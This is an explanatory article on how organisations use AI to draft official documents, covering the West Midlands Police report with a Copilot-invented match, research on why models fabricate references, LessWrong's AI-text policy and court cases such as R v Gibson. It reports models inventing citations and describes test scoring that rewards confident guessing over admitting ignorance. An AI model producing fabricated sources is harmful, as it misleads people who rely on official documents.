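# AI-written official documents: how organisations draft, check and disclose them, and when readers can trust them

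## Official documents and the use of AI to write them

In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave a safety committee in Birmingham a written report on the risks of admitting supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, to a match at Aston Villa. As evidence, it cited a match against West Ham United in November 2023 as the club's most recent in Britain, but no such match took place. A police interviewee said the error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary.

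An official document is a text or image that an organisation issues in its own name and that other people rely on for a decision, a right or their safety. Examples include planning decisions, product recall notices, benefit letters and hazard maps. The stakes depend on who relies on the document, what they may lose, and whether anyone can undo an error.

The report's reader in Birmingham was the safety advisory group, which the city council convenes to advise on the conditions for opening a stadium. The report did not cause the original ban, because the group had decided to exclude the Maccabi supporters on 16 October, before receiving it. However, an earlier police letter, dated 10 October, did contain material from an AI search, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee. The group met again on 24 October, after its chair had stated that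 it would rely on the new report as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban remained in place. The match went ahead on 6 November. The *Sunday Times* questioned the police account on 23 November, too late for a correction to let the supporters attend.

Other documents put their readers at risk in other ways. A safety notice, such as a water company's instruction to boil tap water, goes to people who cannot check it and who act on it within the hour. If it lists the wrong streets, some of them fall ill, and a correction the next morning comes too late for them. A securities filing, the report that a listed company makes to investors and the regulator, has expert readers with time to compare it with last year's. The company can amend it, but that does not reverse the sale for an investor who sold because of a wrong figure. A statement to a court can influence a judge's decision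 about somebody's money or liberty. The other side can challenge the statement, and there may be an appeal, though appealing costs money.

A condolence message from an employer to a dead employee's family is a borderline official document, because the family does not use it to make any decision. It also contains hardly any facts to get wrong. But the family relies on somebody at the firm having been sorry, and if they learn that nobody was, a second message will not restore their trust.

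Organisations use AI to write official documents because it turns notes into a presentable draft in seconds and for very little money. It can also make a specialist's prose clearer, and it helps engineers or nurses who write in a second language to avoid grammatical mistakes that readers would hold against the text. The British government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* argues for AI in policing generally, on the grounds that it improves efficiency and frees resources for neighbourhoods, victims and witnesses. The factsheet's claim is a hope and is not based on measurement, and any saving in drafting has to be weighed against the hours spent checking.

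### How a model comes to invent a source

The software that writes these drafts is a large language model, an AI system trained on text to predict what comes next. In training, the model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal settings until it gives a high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually follows. To write, it picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text, and repeats. This procedure doesn't include looking anything up, so a model can consult a search engine or a database only if someone has connected it to one.

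A reference in a footnote has a rigid form: surnames, year, title, journal and identifying number. The training text contains millions of examples of this form, and the model reproduces it perfectly. For most papers, though, the text offers few chances to learn which surnames belong with which title. Asked for the source of a passage on bladder surgery, the model may begin with a surname common in the field, add some plausible colleagues, build a title from the field's usual vocabulary and finish with a journal that publishes such papers. Each part is likely given the parts before it, but the reference describes a paper that does not exist.

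*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes a mismatch between training, where a language model continues text that people wrote, and use, where it continues its own. The model predicts later words from those it has already written, so a wrong word near the start leads to more errors, with no signal to correct them.

Better training text would not cure the problem, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation compares writing with the easier job of judging. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model as a judge by counting as valid whatever it gives more than a certain probability.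 The rate at which the model writes errors then has a floor:

error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudging) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − (calibration gap)

The calibration gap measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and the paper argues that it is small after the first stage of training. The middle term is tiny when there are many possible wrong answers, and each person's birthday has 364. The floor on the writer's error rate therefore depends mainly on how often the judge is wrong. With no pattern to go on, the judge is wrong about half the time, which pushes the floor towards 100%. In a related result, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if everything in that text was true.

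A model could avoid all this by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom do because most of the tests developers use to compare them give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On average, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point more than "I don't know", so developers who tune their models to these tests get models that guess.

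Like birthdays, references contain details that are hard to guess, and models' errors fall roughly where this theory predicts. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8% of the time, but a correct list of authors only 51.7% of the time. Typically the first author was real and the co-authors were invented. A paper's topic helps a model guess the journal but not the co-authors.

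The models often cited papers that do not exist. The share of responses with an invented reference ranged from 10.2% for the best model to 98.4% for the worst, and was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored so low partly because it declined to answer about half the time; it invented 21.3% of the references it did supply. Fifty of the passages had been published with a fabricated reference, but the models' inventions hardly resembled those, so the models were not simply repeating bad references already in circulation.

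These rates come from tests under hard conditions, in which the prompts required a complete reference and the models had only their training to draw on. The newest model tested dates from May 2026. Models also invent a larger share of their references on obscure subjects than on familiar ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which one model invented 6% of its references on major depression and 28 to 29% on less well-known disorders. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found invented references even from models that could search the web, although searching should help because the model can then copy a record instead of composing one.

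A fabricated source is a reference, quotation or case that a model presents as real but that does not exist or does not support the claim attached to it. Many fabricated sources contain true details, so they pass a quick check. For instance, Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that the false studies in a health report the consultancy wrote for a Canadian province bore the names of real researchers.

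### Editing, drafting and looking things up

"Written with AI" covers several practices that carry different risks. AI-edited text is text that a person wrote and a model then revised. For example, Topaz and colleagues state in their own paper that they used Claude, Anthropic's model, to help edit the manuscript and write analysis code, that they checked the results, and that they "take full responsibility for the content of the publication". AI-drafted text is text that a model wrote first, whether or not a person revised it. It includes both a brief that a lawyer extensively rewrote and a letter that an official skimmed and sent.

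Whether a model drafts a document or edits a person's draft matters because it affects where the claims come from. When a model edits, it works on claims a person has already made, and that person can usually tell if one has changed. A model that drafts may also supply the claims, in prose that looks finished, so whoever revises the draft has to work out which claims have any support. The distinction isn't sharp, since a model asked to tighten a cautious paragraph may make its claims stronger.

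The Birmingham report is an example of using AI for research, which is a separate practice from using it to draft. A police commander prepared the report, and neither the inspectors nor the MPs found that a model had drafted it. However, it included an apparent fact that came from a model. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* uses the case to illustrate how staff take up AI tools without oversight or training from their organisation, often because searches now return an AI summary instead of a list of links.

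The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 1 December 2025 that the phantom match came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January 2026 that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct himself. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not deliberately misled it, since nobody had told him about the use of AI before he gave evidence, though it thought he should have asked harder questions. So a person can sincerely deny that AI was involved in a document that contains an AI-invented fact.

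It is even harder to tell from outside an organisation whether it used AI to write a document. In August 2026 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked a new US health department policy on grants for preventing teenage pregnancy (Cooper 2026, *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). His main objection was that the department's conditions were unexplained and probably unlawful. He also remarked that the department had cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support its claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI generated citations". Public Citizen, whose lawyers acted for three of the four plaintiffs, quotes this passage in *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*. The judge's suspicion about the citations is reasonable, but it does not establish whether a model drafted the policy, padded its notes,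 or had no part in it.

### Is it right, and does anyone answer for it?

Any official document, whether written by a person or an AI, raises two questions. Is the content correct, and does a signatory mean it and take responsibility for it? The signatory is the person or body that issues the document and is accountable for it, even if someone else wrote it.

Checking a document's content against evidence shows whether it is right, regardless of whether a person or AI made the errors. The Birmingham report also included a claim that 5,000 Dutch police officers were deployed in Amsterdam for an earlier Maccabi match. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption". As far as anyone has shown, people made this mistake without AI, and it misled the committee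 as much as the invented match did.

A document can be wrong even when its signatory fully vouches for it. Minnesota's attorney general hired Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation, to give expert evidence in defence of a state law on AI-generated election content. Hancock's signed declaration contained citations that a model had made up, and the judge excluded it, as Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* reported. His signature gave the court someone to hold to account, but it did not ensure that the citations were real. In August 2026, courts were still finding such errors. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reported that a federal court in Tacoma had excluded another expert over invented academic articles.

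Conversely, suppose a company's personnel software detects an employee's death, has a model write to the widow, and sends the letter over the director's printed signature. The name, dates and years of service are correct, but the director has not read the letter and does not know that the man has died. The widow would be right to feel deceived, even though the letter contains no factual errors.

The person who means what a document says is usually also responsible for it, but not always. In *Delano v. Wright County* (2025), a Minnesota case, a lawyer signed and filed a brief for the county with five AI-generated citations to decisions that do not exist. The court held that she had broken the rule under which lawyers vouch for a filing by signing it. It declined to impose sanctions but referred the matter to the state's professional responsibility board. She was responsible for the citations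 whether or not she had believed the cases were real.

When the signatory is an organisation, it is easier to lose track of who is responsible. The elected commissioner who oversees West Midlands Police told MPs that accountability for the supporters' ban lay with the safety advisory group. But the group had taken its facts from the police, who had taken at least one of them from Copilot. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the police watchdog was conducting a gross misconduct investigation into Guildford, who was no longer chief constable, and three other officers and staff.

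## Deciding which documents need a human author

A signatory can answer for a document that somebody else wrote, so an organisation needs a reason to reserve some documents for human authors. People usually give one of four: the text is somebody's testimony, somebody must be able to answer questions about it, the effort of writing shows that the sender cares, or the author works out what to think by writing. People often conflate these reasons, although each applies to different documents and some require less than a human author.

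### Words as testimony

Testimony is a statement that a speaker presents as their own belief or experience and can be questioned about. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, TsviBT argues that a model's text cannot be testimony. TsviBT reasons that readers care more about the thinking behind words than about the words themselves, and that, as of 2025, no such thinking stands behind a model's text. TsviBT concludes that the text cannot do what a person's text does in communication, so people should not share it as if someone had written it, and readers are unwise to read it that way.

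TsviBT argues that the intentions behind a text matter to us, just as the intentions behind an action do, even when different intentions could produce the same result. This answers an objection raised at the start of the piece, that readers see only the text, so identical words should affect them identically even if the writers think differently.

A made-up example shows why it matters whether the writer of a report has checked the facts. Suppose that one cellar in five in a town is damp, and two surveyors each write "no sign of damp" about a house for sale. The first inspects the cellars. She writes that sentence about 95% of dry cellars and, because she sometimes misses things, about 10% of damp ones. The second doesn't inspect the cellars and writes it about every house. Before any report, the odds that the cellar is dry are 4 to 1, or 80%. The first surveyor's report multiplies those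 odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.10, which makes them 38 to 1, or about 97%. The second surveyor's report multiplies them by 1, so the chance stays at 80%.

However, this is a stronger argument for inspection than for human authorship. The same sentence would also be evidence about damp if a model produced it from reliable damp-meter readings, but not if it came from the human surveyor in the car. Much of the content of official documents is like this. For example, someone who reads a notice to boil tap water wants it to list the right streets and has little interest in anyone's state of mind.

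Testimony needs to come from a particular person only when no one else can report the fact. Only the victim of an attack knows how frightened she was. An engineer who certifies a bridge reports her own professional opinion, and the public relies on her having formed one. In such cases it hardly matters whether models think because, as a commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* pointed out, a model's text is not your testimony even if the model has a mind. This argument is stronger than one that depends on what goes on inside a model, but it applies equally to text that another person wrote for you.

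### Someone who can answer questions

In March 2026 LessWrong's moderators based a rule on the essay and announced it in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. They also set aside the question of whether models think, because it was enough that someone other than the author had produced the text. They worried that sentences the author didn't write misinform readers about what the author believes. For example, a reader might ask why the author is so confident of a claim, and the author might reread the sentence and realise that they are not confident of it.

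One argument for human authorship assumes that readers sometimes need to know the reasoning behind a sentence, and that a person who signed the sentence without writing it often can't explain it. Asking the model instead is less reliable, because it may invent a plausible reason just as it may invent a plausible reference.

The reader needs somebody who knows the grounds for what a document says, but that person need not be the author, because people can learn the grounds of a text they did not write. A barrister who takes over a case the night before a hearing can answer for an argument that a colleague drafted. Conversely, an official may have no idea why she wrote a paragraph three years ago.

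LessWrong's moderators based their limits on AI use on who wrote the text. Under their old rule, writers could use a model's help if they spent at least a minute on every 50 words, left out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. The style condition amounted to a ban, which the moderators admit they enforced very inconsistently on established users.

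The new rule counts three kinds of text as "LLM output": text that a model wrote entirely, text that a model drafted and a person revised, and text that a person wrote and a model then "substantially" edited. A footnote explains "substantially" only with "We'll know it when we see it," but a moderator clarified in the comments that changing a few scattered sentences counts as light editing, while rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs counts as heavy. Lightly edited text and computer code are exempt. Authors may also use facts, arguments and examples that a model helped them find, but not the model's wording.

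Authors must put anything that counts as model output in a visually distinct block whose header names the model. They can skip the block for a collapsible section that contains only model output. The moderators also run posts through an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a model wrote a text. They now automatically reject established users' posts that score above a threshold, as they already did with newcomers' posts.

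LessWrong's rule exempts AI used for research, so an author who got the nonexistent West Ham match from an AI search and described it in his own words would not have to label the text. The rule helps readers know what the author thinks, but does little to ensure that the author is right.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected in the comments. He often dictates a rough draft, gives a model the recording and samples of his earlier writing, and then edits the result until he is happy with it. He read the rule as requiring him to label several of his most popular posts as AI output, which he thought readers would take as advice to skip them. He suggested a tag showing how much a model had contributed. A moderator answered that this would miss the point, because posts on the site often report experiences, such as being surprised by a result, and editing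 seldom fixes a post in which a model made up the experience.

Nanda then proposed letting authors declare "I stand by the content of this piece" as fully as if they had written it alone. He would cut any false testimony the model had added. The moderators answered that they did not trust people to make this judgement, particularly as models become more persuasive. New users kept attaching such declarations to poor AI text, and well-regarded users had been making the same mistake, though less often.

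The moderators agreed with Nanda about what an author owes the reader but disagreed about who should judge whether the author has delivered it. One moderator conceded that Nanda's declaration was roughly the real standard and offered to let authors ask for an exception before publishing. The moderators also cleared Nanda's own posts, which had scored zero on their detector. They based their low opinion of authors' judgement on what they see as moderators, and they gave no figures. An organisation can still act on their concern with little effort. Before a director signs a document, a colleague can pick a few sentences and ask how the director knows they are true.

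### Effort as a sign of care

In February 2023 a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. On 16 February the diversity office of Peabody College, the school of education at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, emailed its students and staff about the shooting. Small print described the message as a paraphrase from ChatGPT and cited it, in academic style, as a "personal communication". Two deans and a graduate student had signed the email, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023).

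HuffPost reported that Laith Kayat, a student whose sister was at Michigan State, told the student newspaper there was a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". The associate dean, Nicole Joseph, apologised the next day. In *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, Perrotta quotes her as calling the use of the software "poor judgment", although she said she and her colleagues still believed in the message of inclusivity. Castillo (2023) reports in *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting* that two associate deans stepped back from their duties.

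Joseph stood by the content, which is all that Nanda's declaration requires, but the students were still angry about the lack of effort. Recipients cannot see whether a sender cares, so they look for something an indifferent person would not have bothered to do, such as spending an unpleasant half hour finding words for a grieving stranger. Once a model can write the message in seconds, an indifferent sender can produce the same one as a caring sender, and recipients can no longer tell them apart. A notice in small print does not fix this, because it only confirms that the effort is missing.

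However, the effort put into a message is only a rough guide to the feeling behind it. A manager who spends an evening with a model trying to get a letter right has worked harder than one who dashes off two lines unaided. People also send cards printed with somebody else's verse, and nobody takes offence. But the recipient of a card knows the verse is printed, and can see that someone chose the card and wrote in it. Vanderbilt's email showed little other sign of effort. The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email* noted that the email named no campus organisations that students could contact for support. 6abc, a television station, contrasted it with the more personal language of the vice provost's message a day earlier. A tired administrator could have written something just as empty without any software, but the lack of contacts fits the students'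 suspicion that nobody had thought about them in particular.

Most official documents don't need care in this sense, and a tax notice is no better for having taken longer to write. Effort still matters for these documents because it used to limit how much people wrote. One LessWrong moderator, who wanted a stricter rule than the one adopted, said that an author implicitly vouches that each statement is worth a reader's time. Courts now receive documents that nobody has vouched for in this way. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes AI-generated submissions that make the same point several times in slightly different words and treat every conceivable argument as equally valuable. Generating them saves the sender hours but adds to the work of the judge, who has to read it all.

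### Writing as a way of thinking

Many people find out what they think by trying to write it down. When they struggle with a sentence, they often discover that their argument is missing a reason. Someone who receives a finished draft skips that struggle and may approve an argument they would have abandoned while writing it.

One person who answered Nanda had written two-thirds of a long series of posts by dictating them, having a model tidy the transcripts, and editing the result. They had noticed no difference in quality. Later they said the tidied transcripts were "basically useless" and that they were rewriting everything by hand, and by the end they had replaced almost every sentence. They put little blame on the model. The dictation had skipped steps that other readers needed, and they had missed the gaps because they already understood the subject. This is one person's experience, and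 it counts against dictation as much as against AI, but it shows that an intelligent author can approve a draft for a long time before noticing that it doesn't work.

Many documents, such as a letter telling a pensioner about a new weekly rate, leave the writer nothing to work out. People also think by talking, doing sums and arguing with colleagues, and a model can be a useful opponent in an argument. The case for human writing is therefore strongest when the document is supposed to contain the reasons for a decision. If a planning officer decides to refuse an extension and then has a model write the reasons, the applicant receives reasons that played no part in the refusal. If the officer has to write the reasons herself, she may find them too weak and grant permission.

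### Ghostwriters, lawyers and *R v Gibson*

Ghostwriting is a problem for all of these arguments. Politicians read out speeches that other people wrote, press officers make up quotations for chief executives to approve, and lawyers draft their clients' statements. Hardly anyone feels deceived by this. It is not obvious why using a model's words should be less acceptable than using another person's.

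Audiences accept speechwriting partly by convention. They know that politicians have speechwriters, and the politician adopts the speech by delivering it in public. Conventions change, and in ten years people may assume that a model drafted every letter from their bank, in which case such a letter will deceive nobody. A more lasting difference between speechwriters and models is that a speechwriter gets the claims from the speaker, can ask what the speaker means and can refuse to write something false. A model given one line of instructions will usually supply the remaining claims itself, though it has fewer to supply if it is given full notes.

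In other respects, a press release written by AI is no different from one written by a press officer. A chief executive who hasn't read the release doesn't mean what is in it, whoever wrote it, and a press officer can write that the company is "thrilled" when nobody there is. Anyone who objects to AI-written releases for these reasons should also object to press officers writing them.

Police officers and solicitors in England routinely write other people's witness statements, so English lawyers have had to settle how far a ghostwriter may go. An officer may take an account over the telephone, write it up and read it back. A lawyer may suggest matters that the witness has left out. According to the barristers Dolan and Hill, the statement must accurately reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and keep to facts, without argument or unauthorised opinion. The witness must read the statement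 or hear it read, then sign it as true. Lawyers were breaking these conditions long before they had AI. In *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013), a High Court judge found that a statement full of argument and commentary was an abuse and that those parts should be struck out.

The Court of Appeal applied the same standard to a model on 22 September 2026, in *R v Jerome Gibson* (EWCA Crim 1302). Gibson had pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening with a bladed article and two offences of damaging property, and received 44 months in prison. He sought permission to appeal against the sentence, arguing, among other grounds, that the prosecution had relied on a victim personal statement that a police officer had produced with Microsoft Copilot. In a victim personal statement, a victim tells the court how a crime affected them.

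The officer had uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked the model for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The statement was to focus on the knife offence, cover the abuse as a whole and meet the "higher harm category for sentencing". The officer then quoted the sentencing guideline and told the model to aim for "the highest sentence and the most tear-jerking VPS", to make a judge weep.

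The statement drew on what the victim had said, but the Court of Appeal said it read very much like rhetoric or advocacy. The sentencing judge seems to have noticed this too, and relied only on the facts that the offender had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. She had said so herself in her interview. The court therefore held that the statement had not increased the sentence, and rejected this ground of appeal. But it called the officer's use of AI "deplorable". The judges told police never to produce witness statements "in this way", and said that criminal courts must not rely on any that are. The officer is off frontline duties and under investigation over this case and others.

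Dolan and Hill argue that the wrong was corrupting the evidence, and that AI was only the means. They are right that a human ghostwriter with the same instructions would have done the same damage. The words "in this way" also leave open whether an officer may ask a model for a plain summary of an interview, which the victim then corrects. But it would be hard to show that the model's wording had not influenced such a statement. A frightened person given a fluent account of her own feelings may sign it because it sounds better than anything she would have said.

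By late October, police forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of AI, including preparing court statements (Thorne, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, 2026). The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that witnesses declare their use of AI (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). A model can also affect testimony without writing any of it. In July, So (2026) reported in *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* that a British trial had halted because the complainant had prepared for court with AI-generated documents.

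An Arizona court reached a different outcome in *State v. Horcasitas*, eight days after *Gibson*. A jury had convicted the defendant of manslaughter for shooting a man dead at a traffic light. At sentencing, the victim's family played a video that mixed real recordings of him with an AI likeness, which forgave the killer in words his sister had imagined. The judge praised the video, treated the forgiveness as coming from the victim's heart and imposed ten and a half years. The appeal court upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*). Everyone in the courtroom knew that the likeness was artificial, but this did not make the sentencing fair, because the video still presented the sister's words as the victim's own.

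The Arizona sentence was overturned and the English one upheld largely because the Arizona judge relied on the invented words, while the English judge ignored the rhetoric. In both cases the appeal judges objected to an account that was not properly the victim's. People set the same limit on human ghostwriters, who may improve the wording, and even supply the argument in a speech, but may not supply what a witness saw or felt.

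### A test for sorting documents

The arguments that survive the comparison with ghostwriters are narrower than a general demand for human authors. They suggest three questions, which an organisation can ask in this order before anyone opens a model:

1. Will readers rely on the text as one person's own experience or feeling? If so, that person should write it. If they cannot, another person should take it down and read it back to them.
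2. Does the text give reasons, opinions or forecasts that somebody still has to work out? If so, the person who will answer for them should write the draft. A model may then edit it, with every change visible.
3. Do all the claims already exist in a reliable record, and will someone who knows the subject have time to compare each one with it before release? If so, a model may draft the text. If not, a person should write it, and a model may at most edit.

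Changes made by a model should stay visible. LessWrong's moderators warn that authors easily miss added qualifiers and swapped words because they skim smooth prose.

Here is how the questions sort six documents.

| Document | What decides it | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Letter giving a pensioner a new weekly rate | Every fact is in the payment record | Draft |
| Notice to boil tap water | The facts are on record, but there is little time to check them | Draft the standard wording in advance; a person enters the streets |
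| Refusal of planning permission | The officer's reasons are the substance of the document | Edit |
| A company's explanation to investors of a fall in sales | Managers must form a view of the cause | Edit |
| Victim personal statement | Only the victim knows how the crime affected them | Nothing; a person writes it |
| Condolence letter to an employee's family | The family relies on somebody having been sorry | Nothing; a person writes it |

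Many documents have some parts that a model can draft and others that need a human author, so it is often better to ask the questions about each part separately. In the company's report to investors, a model can draft the paragraph that restates the sales table, because anyone in the finance department can check it against the accounts. The next paragraph explains why customers left, and there is no such record to check it against. In a planning refusal, a model could use the file to draft the site description and the list of plans received.

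The questions are hardest on people who find writing difficult. A director who dreads writing to an employee's widow will be tempted to ask a model for a dignified letter. He could instead ask a colleague what her husband was like to work with, then use the answer to write three sentences himself.

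## Drafting with AI in companies and public bodies

Some large American companies now have an AI model write the first draft of their reports to investors. The chipmaker ON Semiconductor and the server company Hewlett Packard Enterprise do this for quarterly and annual filings, which their executives then edit, according to *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article. ON's finance chief, Thad Trent, said the company was getting to the point of "Write the whole section for me." A whole section usually includes explanations, which managers still need to work out themselves.

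The figures for time saved come from executives. ON now reports its quarterly results about eight days after closing its books, down from ten, according to the Controllers Council, an association for company accountants. ON also uses AI to find information for accounting entries, so it is unclear how much of the two-day gain came from drafting. David Solomon, chief executive of the bank Goldman Sachs, claimed that AI can do 95% of an S-1, the document a company files to register shares for sale in the US, in minutes, where six people used to need two weeks. *GenAI and ESG*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, quotes him but gives no breakdown of the 95%, and the other 5% could easily include the sentences that lawyers and bankers argue over longest.

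### From source file to signature

Suppose a company that makes valves for hospital ventilators uses a model to draft the risk section of its annual report. Someone first has to choose which documents to give the model. For supply risks, that should be the head of supply, who knows which stock figures are final and which are guesses from an email. Old material is a common hazard. Companies in Japan frequently write their risk disclosures by revising last year's text, according to *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality with a Multidimensional Text Analysis* (2026). If the documents include last year's report, the new draft may repeat a stock figure that is a year out of date. If they contain too little information, the model fills the gaps with plausible claims, sometimes with fabricated sources, and nobody at the company can trace them.

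The US Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains, almost skipped this step when it showed staff how to write rules with Google's Gemini model. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in January 2026 that more than 100 employees had attended the demonstration the month before. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords. Gemini then produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a rule it plans to make.

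The legal or reporting team usually writes the template and the instructions. If the template has a heading for every kind of risk, the model will write something under each, even where the company has nothing to report. Telling the model to sound confident tends to remove caveats from the draft. Instructions can also set the emotional tone, as in *R v Gibson*, where the police officer asked for a tear-jerking statement and received one. It is better to instruct the model to write "not in the sources" where the sources lack the information, and to name the source file after each claim, so that the team can check the claims and then delete the notes. A draft that gives every risk a paragraph of the same length, regardless of severity, probably came from a poor template.

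The drafter then generates the text, preferably one section at a time, and compares each section with its sources before starting the next. If two sections give different figures for the same thing, nobody has made this check. A model may present one fact as the cause of another when the source only mentions both, such as a flooded plant and a fall in sales. It may also leave out something essential from a draft that looks complete. One employee recalled that the transportation department's demonstration notice seemed to lack the text of the rule itself.

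Next the head of supply revises the draft, and the main danger is that she will like it and change too little. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked people to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and the participants changed it only 23% of the time. The accounting researcher Jasmijn Bol has run experiments on how employees work with AI. According to Esade, employees may lose their sense of responsibility for a text when AI writes it, but they stay more engaged when AI only gives feedback on their own writing. The presenter at the transportation department left any errors for staff to catch, and one employee concluded that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". Proofreaders can find mistakes in a text but are badly placed to notice what it leaves out. If the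 record of changes shows only commas and synonyms, the expert has probably just proofread the draft.

Lawyers and technical specialists need the power to stop a document and enough time to read it. By January 2026 the transportation department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, nevertheless wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told a meeting, according to notes that ProPublica saw. The problem he wanted to solve was real, because writing a federal rule can take years. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it made sense to try AI tools, though with a lot of scepticism.

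Reviewers can make a document worse even when they have enough time. *Drafting Risk Factors in a New AI Era*, a blog post by the law firm Cooley, notes that companies fear shareholder lawsuits. A vague sentence is harder to prove wrong than a specific one, so lawyers have a reason to soften the text. It is a bad sign if all their comments do this and they never ask for a fact.

The signatory makes the final decision. In the US, false or misleading statements in a company's filings can lead to civil and criminal liability, so a finance chief has good reason to read the final version and not just a summary. Signatories can still miss errors. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued a policy on its own use of AI. It carries the signature of the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, but still has the unfinished effective date "JULY XX, 2026". Nothing suggests that a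 model wrote the policy, and people left blanks in templates long before AI.

The policy sets a higher standard than the demonstration. When staff use AI for a final action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. However, the department automatically destroys prompts and outputs after seven days, except for official records, which staff must move to a separate system. If a court examines a rule two years later, the department may no longer be able to show what the model was given. An organisation that expects such scrutiny should keep the source files, the instructions and the first draft with the signed version.

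The US Treasury has also reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). In Britain, Falcon Windsor and Insig AI's *Your Precocious Intern* (2025) drew on work with 40 companies from the FTSE share indices and found that they increasingly used AI in reporting, often without training, a policy or oversight, according to Turner, in *New Research Warns Against AI Use in Corporate Reporting*. The finding is plausible, although Falcon Windsor sells advice on corporate reporting and Insig AI sells AI tools for analysing it.

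### Easier prose, less information

US-listed companies have to tell investors the main risks to their business. Readers have complained for years that these risk sections are bloated and repetitive, and a model can tidy them quickly. Giulia Redigolo of Esade and Niccolò Marcarini of Cattolica University in Milan examined what happens to the content when one does. They analysed more than 5 million sentences from risk sections that US companies published between 2019 and 2024, and compared those from before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Redigolo presents the results in Esade's *When AI writes risk* and in the Esade podcast *From progress to loss*.

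After the launch, the researchers found 38% more AI-generated sentences. Risk sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. Investors traded less in response to them, the share price moved less, and in the minutes after publication it took longer to reflect the news.

Redigolo offers two explanations for the weaker reaction. Uniform language may make new information harder to spot, especially when dozens of companies publish on the same day. Or investors may have learned to expect little from these sections and stopped reading them closely. More AI text was also associated with more trading by small investors, but not with a clear decline in how well prices reflected information overall. Redigolo suspects that professionals get the missing detail from other sources, while small investors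 are more likely to take the polished document at face value.

The 38% figure depends on how the researchers identified AI-generated sentences. Companies don't label them, so researchers have to infer authorship from the wording, and Redigolo does not explain how she and Marcarini did this. If the 38% is a relative increase, their method must already have classed some sentences as AI-generated before ChatGPT existed, when few companies can have been drafting with a model. If the method flagged 10 sentences in every 100 before the launch, nearly all of them written by people, it would flag 13.8 after a 38% rise. At the same error rate, people would also have written about 10 of those 13.8, or 72%, and this share is the same whatever the starting figure. Unless the researchers corrected for false alarms, their measure of AI use would mostly reflect how closely a company's prose resembles a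 model's.

If a method recognises AI by its smooth, standard phrasing, it will give high scores to risk sections with that phrasing, whoever wrote them. Some of the findings would then be circular, since it would be no surprise that high-scoring sections are smooth and standard, or that investors learn little from them.

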